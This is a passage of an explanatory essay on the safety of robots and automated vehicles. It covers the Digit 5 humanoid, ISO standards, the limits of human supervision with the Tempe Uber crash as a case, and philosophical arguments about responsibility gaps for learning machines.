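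Digit 5 is heavy enough to make a fall dangerous. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* gives its weight as 129 kg and its height as 1.81 m. If its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 m in a fall, it would release about 1,000 joules, compared with the 15 joules of a 30 kg hot-drink robot moving at 1 m/s. Limiting a humanoid's walking speed does little to reduce the energy of a fall, and the safe distance has to include the length of its body.

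Graded responses also bring back the problem of detection, because Digit 5 must recognise where people are to choose between stepping aside and sitting down. It does this with artificial intelligence and several kinds of sensor. A separate safety controller triggers the response if someone gets too close, but it cannot respond to a person the sensors miss. Sitting down also takes time and requires the knees to be working. Agility plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how the robot behaves in ordinary workplaces without barriers.

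Other makers have chosen different compromises. Mint reports that Neura Robotics designed its 80 kg humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault, such as a failed knee joint, and to collapse onto itself if it cannot. Dexmate avoids legs and puts the battery and electronics in a heavy wheeled base. Wheels seem the better choice on flat floors unless the job needs legs.

No single stop function suits every emergency with a balancing robot. If its arm has pinned someone against a shelf, the arm must stop pushing immediately, but if someone is kneeling beside the robot, the leg motors must stay on so that it doesn't fall on them. A designer could release the arms immediately and keep the legs powered, but this would help only if the legs could still balance the robot with its arms hanging loose and perhaps a 20 kg box falling out of them.

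### What technical standards require

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has a 2025 edition in two parts, one for the robot and one for its installation. According to IBF Solutions, the first part now separates robots too weak to pose a significant hazard from all others and sets lower requirements for the weaker robots' control systems. The second part now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066 and covers three ways for people and robots to work together: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot keeps its distance, or the robot limits its power and force so that contact does not injure anyone.

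According to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, the second part also covers emergency, protective and normal stops, speed limits and minimum separation distances. IDEC lists cybersecurity and a single point of control among the part's new sections. These two sections matter for human authority because a stop button gives people little control if a second operator or an intruder can restart the robot from another screen.

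Standards of this kind grade safety functions by performance level, from *a* to *e*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports level *d* for the functions of Digit's on-board safety controller, which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure counts breakdowns of the safety function, for example from a faulty circuit, but not cases where a learned detector runs as built and still overlooks a person. Agility is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, on artificial intelligence in safety functions, and wants makers to measure how well learned models perform and to keep monitoring them after deployment.

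Existing standards do not fully cover robots that balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft. In September it was still under committee review, and member countries were to vote on it afterwards, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, after Agility Robotics' first Digit 5 robots are due to reach customers.

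The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a kitchen. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications.

ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for the hot-drink robot. A revision that will replace the 2014 edition was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. ISO says the revision covers service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee's criticism that the revision deals with identifying hazards and assessing risks, but sets no limits, proposes no testing methods and has no means of enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working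 together. If Lee is right, a maker could follow the new standard and still have to decide for itself how many people the detector is allowed to miss.

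## How well people supervise robots

Suppose the maker of the hot-drink robot learns that its person detector misses too many people, and tells owners to watch the robot whenever it carries a mug. One owner watches every trip for the first week. After three months and about 360 uneventful trips, she watches television instead. The instruction gave her formal authority over each trip, but she can no longer intervene in time because she isn't watching the robot.

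### Why watching a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a problem with human supervision in chemical plants and other process industries. Designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks they could not automate. These usually include watching for failures and taking over when one occurs.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the human observer, but someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

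Skills also decay without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years only monitoring may be a beginner again. Such a person takes over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

Understanding the situation takes time. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who has to act within seconds cannot prepare this way. A person also cannot check a fast program's decisions one by one as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the program because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whether the person should overrule it.

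A robot's past success can make people worse at supervising it. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught about 82% of an automated system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. Complacency is not simply laziness, because failures can be very rare. If the hot-drink robot fails once in 100,000 trips and makes four a day, its owner would have to watch for about 68 years, on average, to see one failure.

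### How long people take to react

Bainbridge mostly argued from short descriptions of other people's research. Far more data now exists on one part of the problem, how long drivers need to take over from an automated car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In nearly all the studies, people sat in a driving simulator with hands and feet off the controls until an alert or hazard required them to brake, steer or press a button.

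Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and so had little reason to hurry. The table gives differences between conditions within the same studies.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, against less | +1.35 s |
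| Holding a device such as a phone, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, against no other task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| An alert, against no alert | −0.58 s |
| An alert with sound, against a purely visual one | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert | +1.19 s |

The last two rows are each based on five or fewer studies. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car travels about 55 metres in 2.72 seconds, and the extra 1.33 seconds for a handheld device adds 27 metres.

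Safety depends more on the slow drivers than on the average one. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between people (correlation 0.82). In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that some individuals may have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers. They also point out that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. Someone who grabs the wheel within two seconds may still steer the wrong way. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, so they were probably more alert than someone on a hundredth uneventful trip.

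### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign legal fault. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

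| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
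| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

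The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never predicted that she would cross the road. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the data that would have shown she was crossing.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay applied whenever avoiding a crash required very hard braking, and the software gave the operator no alert during that second. If the car could no longer avoid the crash within the software's braking limits, the software slowed it gradually instead of braking as hard as possible to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator in such emergencies, but Vasquez got her first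 warning 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in the simulator studies.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

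Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. According to records, her phone account had streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but there was no such activity in its data. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the force of the impact. The average takeover time falls within that range, so even an attentive operator might not have saved Herzberg.

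Poor training does not explain the crash; Vasquez needed a way to stay attentive on a route she knew well. She had completed a course of about three weeks, and Uber's programme included practice with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

Uber had made this harder about five months earlier, when it cut the crew from two people to one to run more cars. The second person's main job was to record unusual events, but they could also watch the road and remind the driver to do so. If two people each look away 34% of the time, independently, both are looking away at once about 12% of the time. Colleagues who chat would do worse, though probably still better than one person alone.

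Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The division that ran the tests had no dedicated safety manager.

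The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to deal with complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. A county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in March 2019, according to Fortune (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment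 in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that her lawyers disputed the account of the phones, saying she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

### The moral crumple zone

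Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The public and sometimes the courts blame the nearest person, even though that person had only limited control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

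Elish's clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had little recent practice at flying by hand. They stalled the aircraft by raising its nose. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. News coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes.

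Tempe fits this pattern only in part. Vasquez could have stopped the car, and she broke a rule meant to prevent this danger, so it was not wrong to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had made the outcome depend on one person's attention, which decades of research predicted would lapse. The criminal case dealt with her lapse but not with the decisions that made it so dangerous. The NTSB, which investigated the accident, took a wider view and addressed its six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state motor vehicle officials.

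Elish chose a few well-known accidents to illustrate moral crumple zones, so it is hard to tell how common they are. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after its software misled the technicians. The press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault. The technicians had had no way of noticing it. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public at once and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

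A stop button creates that appearance. If the hot-drink robot scalds a visitor, the maker can point out that the owner had a button and was not watching. In one respect, Tempe was better suited to supervision than most homes will be, because Vasquez had training and Uber paid her to watch. The robot's owner is untrained and unpaid, although her robot is much slower than a car.

### Where supervision works

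Bainbridge thought people could supervise a process that can safely run on for several minutes after a fault, because they have time to work out what is wrong. A process that fails within seconds needs an automatic response, and if no reliable one exists and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Between these extremes, people can gain time by using responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator.

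Robotic surgery with hand controls avoids much of the problem of supervising a robot because the surgeon makes every movement. This keeps the surgeon's attention on the patient, exercises their skills and keeps them up to date on the operation. When a robot mills bone by itself, the surgeon has less to do but can usually stop it without making matters worse, because the bone doesn't change while the robot is stopped. Stopping is riskier in soft tissue, where a bleeding vessel goes on bleeding after the robot stops.

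Slow robots give their supervisors more time. At 0.3 m/s, the hot-drink robot takes nearly seven seconds to cover two metres, which is enough time for many people to react if they are looking. They don't need to be looking if the robot asks for help and waits. A needless stop only lets the tea cool a little.

### Remote help on request

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat. When a car's software encounters an unclear situation, such as a blocked street, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant sees the camera images and answers or suggests a route, while the software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. Nobody has to watch an uneventful road, and a slow answer normally delays the car without making it less safe.

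A few people can help many cars, but only if the cars ask for help at different times. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Suppose that 1,000 robots each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. On average, about 17 assistants would be busy, so a staff of 30 could easily keep up. If some event made every robot ask once every five minutes, the work would require 200 assistants, and most of the robots would have to wait.

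In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo said that its cars could treat dark lights as four-way stops, but that they sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a human assistant. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked streets. Waiting is safe for a robotaxi's passengers but could endanger someone in an ambulance stuck behind it.

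A more basic limit of help on request is that software can request help only with problems it detects. Uber's software might have requested help in Tempe, because it kept changing its classification of Herzberg for several seconds. But if a detector classified a child as a cushion with high confidence, it would not trigger a request.

Humanoid makers also use remote workers, but often to guide the robot's movements directly. When a *Wall Street Journal* columnist tried 1X's NEO in October 2025, a company employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Direct control keeps the operator busy, so complacency is less of a danger than delay and a poor view. However, an owner who has watched NEO handle glasses well under an employee's control may trust it too much when its own policy takes over.

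### Crash rates of driverless cars

The safety record of driverless cars is relevant to whether they need a person at the wheel. In 2025 Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re had earlier made a similar comparison over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

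Waymo contributed to both comparisons and had an interest in the result. Its cars also drive only in areas and conditions the company has chosen, and researchers have to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. Even so, these problems are unlikely to account for such large differences. The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers.

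A fair comparison should also count crashes that look like another driver's fault. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Elish noticed a similar pattern in Google's test cars and suggested they may have driven in ways other drivers did not expect. If so, blaming only the driver behind would make the automated car look safer than it was.

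Waymo's figures measure the safety of a whole system that includes remote assistants, not of the software alone. They are still evidence against the idea that a car is safe only if somebody watches it constantly. Unlike Uber's cars, Waymo's have nobody in the driver's seat, but they do not need anyone to react within a second.

### When a supervisor reduces harm

Inattention makes it harder for a supervisor to do more good than harm. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful and the supervisor catches half of the harmful ones, they do more good than harm only if they wrongly override fewer than about one good decision in 2,000, as calculated earlier. If they watch only two-thirds of the time, they catch a third of the harmful decisions, and the limit falls to about one in 3,000. More warning time would raise the share they catch and let them check before overriding.

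The maker of the hot-drink robot should therefore start with the time available to stop it. If some owners need six seconds to notice a problem, understand it and press the stop button, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s will have travelled 1.8 metres. The button can help when the robot heads for the wrong room or carries an open mug towards a sleeping grandchild at the far end of the hall, but it cannot be the main protection for someone who steps out of a doorway half a metre ahead. The robot needs automatic braking for that, and it has to stay safe even if nobody presses the button.

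The robot should also sound an alert and show what it has detected, because an owner who hears only "help needed" still has to work out why. The owner should occasionally practise stopping the robot, preferably in staged exercises, because Bainbridge warned that adding artificial failures to normal operation would make people distrust the machine.

An employer that hires people to supervise robots has to supervise those people too. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, removed the one-second delay and reduced its top testing speed to 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at that speed.

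## Responsibility when nobody could predict the robot

Suppose a maker has taken all these precautions and its hot-drink robot still scalds someone. The robot keeps learning in the home, and its owner praises it when her tea arrives hot. Over several months it has learned to take the corner by the sofa faster, though always below its speed cap. One afternoon a neighbour is kneeling beside the sofa to pick up a glove. The robot detects him late and brakes hard, and an open mug of tea tips over his arm. Neither the maker nor the owner predicted this, and there may be nobody the neighbour can rightly blame.

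Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. The term comes from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. The lecturer John Danaher, quoted in the Irish Times (2023), calls the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but there is now a large literature on responsibility gaps.

### The argument for a gap

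In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer is. This applies even to a candle. People who burn down their house with one are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

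The argument that learning machines upset this arrangement has six steps:

1. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in normal use.
2. They therefore lack sufficient control over it.
3. A person is responsible for something only if they had control over it (the control requirement).
4. The makers and users are therefore not responsible for the harm it does.
5. Nobody else is responsible either.
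6. There is therefore a responsibility gap.

Matthias supports the claim about prediction by describing how programmers lose control in stages. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct the errors. A neural network has no list of rules to inspect, so people can only test it and watch the results. If it also keeps learning in use, it has to try actions that may fail, so errors are part of how it works and not simply flaws in the product.

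Two imagined Mars rovers illustrate the difference. A technician on Earth steers one into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. The other rover steers itself, using what it has learned about the terrain on Mars, and also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written. In an example closer to the scald, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops round the flat and injures a small child.

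Nobody is to blame for either loss, so the lack of blame cannot explain why the loss of the self-steering rover should count as a responsibility gap and the other only as an accident. Matthias needs a further reason to think that somebody *ought* to be responsible for the rover's loss, and critics have concentrated on this weakness.

Matthias does not propose giving up learning machines. Simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration, and most people would not want to leave these tasks undone. Society would therefore have to find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

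### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a stronger conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the aircraft itself could be responsible.

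The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. If the aircraft learns from experience, it may also make choices that the programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will miss their target. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's order then influences the attack but doesn't determine it.

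The last candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. It could be responsible only if it could be punished, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move people to sympathy, and to make amends if the aircraft turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war to spare human soldiers would no longer make sense. Child soldiers are in a similar position to the aircraft, because they act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to answer for what they do.

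Sparrow also relies on the principle that somebody must be able to answer for each death in war. Respect for an enemy requires at least this, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Without such a person, nobody could prosecute war crimes. Accidents that are nobody's fault happen in every war, so the objection is only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. If autonomous weapons do this, using them is wrong. Requiring a human to approve each attack would help for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement once it makes their weapons slower than the enemy's.

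The argument applies to machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values. Sparrow concedes that existing weapons are closer to artillery, and the hot-drink robot has only operational autonomy. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, object that even a learning weapon acts within limits its designers set. They think it is misleading to reason as if its autonomy were the same as a person's.

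### Predicting that a robot will sometimes fail

A maker can know that its robots will scald people even if it cannot predict whom or when. Suppose it has sold 10,000 hot-drink robots, each robot makes four trips a day, and one trip in a million ends in a scald. The robots make 14.6 million trips a year, so the maker should expect about 15 scalds. The chance of a year without any is less than one in a million. Choosing to sell the robots anyway can be wrong, even though the maker cannot name the victims.

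Matthias anticipated this reply and argued that even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, errors are still possible, so the figure does not help to decide who is responsible for one. But a guarantee against errors is too much to ask. Surgeons cannot give one either, and a surgeon who takes a foolish risk is still to blame if the operation goes badly as a result.

One of Matthias's own examples supports the critics. A program diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias says the programmer did the best possible and that society has chosen to use a risky technology because its benefits seem to outweigh its risks. That may be right, but people still decided in advance which errors were more acceptable, and a patient with a false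 diagnosis can reasonably ask them to defend that decision.

This objection holds only if someone could have foreseen the harm in enough detail to act. Something will go wrong with every product, and foreseeing only that doesn't help anyone take precautions. A maker who foresees that the detector will sometimes miss people near the floor has enough detail. Foreseeing that a robot that learns at home will pick up untested habits is vaguer, but the maker can still respond by freezing the weights or adding fixed limits. For example, the maker of the robot dog could have capped its speed without thinking of galloping.

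*Learning robots interacting with humans* outlines research to help people anticipate harmful errors and deal with them. Some harms will remain that careful people could not have foreseen even in outline. The case for a responsibility gap is much stronger for these harms, though they are probably rarer than Matthias's argument suggests. PAC guarantees limit only how often a program errs, so they do not rule out such harms.

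### Control by command and delegation

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts the control requirement but denies that commanders lack control. On this account, a person has control over an outcome if there is an order for which both of these statements are true:

- If they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
- If they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

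Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone bombs a particular lorry. The commander did not control the bombing of that lorry, because in a similar situation the drone might have bombed another lorry or none, but did control whether the drone was there and might bomb something. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. To show that such control can be enough for responsibility, Himmelreich imagines a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer could not control which of them died but is plainly responsible.

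That killer wanted somebody to die, whereas a commander may have hoped for the opposite of what happened. Himmelreich therefore adds a mountain rescue example. An injured climber will die without help, so the head of the rescue service sends rangers despite the known danger, and the climber and one ranger die. The head must explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Whether the head is to blame depends on further facts, such as what evidence they had and whether they were reckless.

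Controlling a probabilistic outcome means little more than deciding whether to send the machine out. In that sense, anyone who sells a kitchen knife controls the risk that someone will be stabbed with it. Himmelreich's argument gives a good reason to make people answer for deploying a machine, but whether they are to blame depends on whether the risk was worth taking. The argument also assumes that the person had a real choice. If the hot-drink robot's owner would otherwise have no help at all, she has less of a choice than a general does.

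Himmelreich mentions a related suggestion by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who compares robots to partners working under people's supervision and authority. Nyholm discussed two crashes in 2016. Google accepted some responsibility for one, while Tesla stressed that its drivers kept control and responsibility. De Jong points out in a response to Nyholm that both companies promised to update their cars' software. Tesla's answer looks incomplete because the company, unlike its drivers, could change how every car would behave next time.

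In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) describes a case much like the scald. A care home's robots help residents stand up, adapting their pressure and speed to each person. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter accepts that people may lack control and knowledge at the moment of such a harm, but traces responsibility back to those who delegated the task, including the people who put the robot to work and those who designed and approved it for that work.

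Porter distinguishes attributing the harm to these people, which makes the harm a proper basis for judging them, from blaming them for it. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the robot's purpose did not justify the risk. This strict standard seems fair to a maker that chose the purpose and profits from it, but harsh on a carer whose employer told them to use the robot.

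*Responsibility beyond Control*, by Van de Poel and Sand, describes a paradox in which new technology gives people more control over their surroundings but also produces risks they can hardly control. Delegation involves the same paradox. The hot-drink robot gives its owner back control over when she has tea, but leaves her less control over how it reaches her.

### Responsibility without control

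Marino and Tamburrini accept the control requirement for moral blame, but think Matthias was wrong to extend it to all responsibility. Courts often have to decide who should compensate for a harm when its causes are unclear and nobody is plainly at fault. Producers, for example, are liable for some harms because they expect to profit from the activity. The Latin maxim is *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, roughly "whoever takes the benefits takes the burdens". For learning robots, society then mainly has to decide which harms it can tolerate and how to share the cost.

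This is a good answer to Matthias, who deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together and says the gap threatens both. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) later proposed five criteria for purely legal responsibility. But compensation without fault does not settle the moral question. The neighbour may receive money for his burnt arm and still feel that somebody should have to face him.

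In 2016 Danaher named one part of this problem the retribution gap. People who suffer serious harm often want to see a culprit punished, but after an accident with a robot there may be no culprit. They may then blame a scapegoat, such as the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone. It is not clear that anyone should satisfy the desire for punishment. If nobody did wrong, punishing someone would be unjust, however badly the victim wanted it. The retribution gap is therefore a better reason to explain accidents carefully than to look for someone to punish.

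Another proposal is that someone accept responsibility in advance. Royakkers and Olsthoorn cite Champagne and Tonkens, who suggest that a high-ranking officer could give a "blank check" covering whatever a robot does, in exchange for the prestige of the post. If no officer will agree, the army should not use the robot. Anyone who has to sign such a promise has a strong reason to study the robot first. However, a promise cannot transfer moral blame. A product manager who signs for 10,000 hot-drink robots may be obliged to explain every scald, and perhaps to resign, without having done anything wrong.

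Some philosophers reject the control requirement even for moral blame. Himmelreich notes that believers in moral luck think people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. On this view, if two drivers are equally careless and only one hits a child, that driver is responsible for more. Anyone who finds this plausible has little reason to accept a responsibility gap.

### Parents, dog owners and commanders

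Marino and Tamburrini compare makers and owners of robots to parents, who sometimes have to answer for damage by a child they failed to educate or supervise. Sparrow uses the same comparison for the opposite purpose, since parents stop answering for their children once the children grow up. But a robot never comes to understand why scalding people is wrong, so it cannot take over responsibility as a child gradually does. Makers also design their robots, sell thousands of copies and can change how they behave overnight with an update, none of which parents can do with children. All these differences give the maker more to answer for than a parent.

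Dogs are like robots in that they learn and act by themselves but never become responsible. Few people find responsibility for a dog bite mysterious. Himmelreich notes that his definition of a responsibility gap would include harm by animals, which he takes as a reason to ask whether such gaps are a problem in themselves. But people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know that a growl is a warning. A robot that has learned to take corners too fast gives no such warning. A robot's maker, unlike a dog breeder, can also change its behaviour after the sale.

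Military commanders have authority over people who act out of their sight, and the US Army holds them responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do". But soldiers understand their orders, can refuse unlawful ones and can face trial, so the commander's responsibility is added to theirs, whereas with a robot it would have to replace the soldier's. Commanders also have a duty to take reasonable measures against war crimes. Royakkers and Olsthoorn report that the military lawyer Charles Dunlap thinks this duty requires a reasonable understanding of the foreseeable consequences of using a robot, and that commanders are not responsible for unforeseeable ones.

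The owner of the hot-drink robot gives it orders, but she is not trained to command it and cannot inspect what it has learned. The maker decides what the robot can do, tests it and can change it, so in these respects the maker is more like the commander than the owner is.

### Blaming the robot or the company

People sometimes blame machines. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012) cites a 1995 study in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for wrong decisions about radiation treatment and job applicants. In a 2006 experiment with a delivery robot, participants blamed the robot more when it decided by itself whether to continue than when it asked a person for confirmation.

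Hellström treats responsibility as a matter of degree that people assign to others, and expects them to assign more of it to robots with greater "autonomous power". Autonomous power is how much a machine can do and decide on its own, and at what level, including its ability to learn. A landmine goes off without human help but has little autonomous power because exploding is all it can do. Hellström's account may predict well whom people will blame, but it does not show that they are right. He wants designers to use such research to control unwanted tendencies to blame robots. If the neighbour blames the robot, he may stop asking questions about its maker.

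According to *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, most philosophers think today's robots do not meet the conditions for moral agency. Porter agrees, but thinks a future robot that learned to act out of genuine concern for others might bear a small share of responsibility. The hot-drink robot avoids people because it lost points for contact during training, and it cannot regret scalding someone or understand the neighbour's complaint.

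The philosopher David Gunkel has examined proposals to spread responsibility across a network of people and machines. Such proposals fit the way many accidents happen, but they leave the neighbour with no single person who owes an apology.

A company is a better candidate for responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, explain that organisations can make decisions through procedures even when no member directly supports the result. Many philosophers also regard organisations as moral agents, able to take moral considerations into account. Suppose five teams at the robot's maker each accepted a small weakness, and the scald would not have happened without all five. No employee did anything seriously wrong, but the company may have, because it had no procedure for checking how the weaknesses combined. It can apologise, pay compensation and change how it tests robots.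 Matthias told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that writers on the subject have confused several separate problems with one another. The table applies their distinctions to the scald.

| Gap | What is missing | Possible example |
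|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Everyone who contributed to the scald has a valid excuse |
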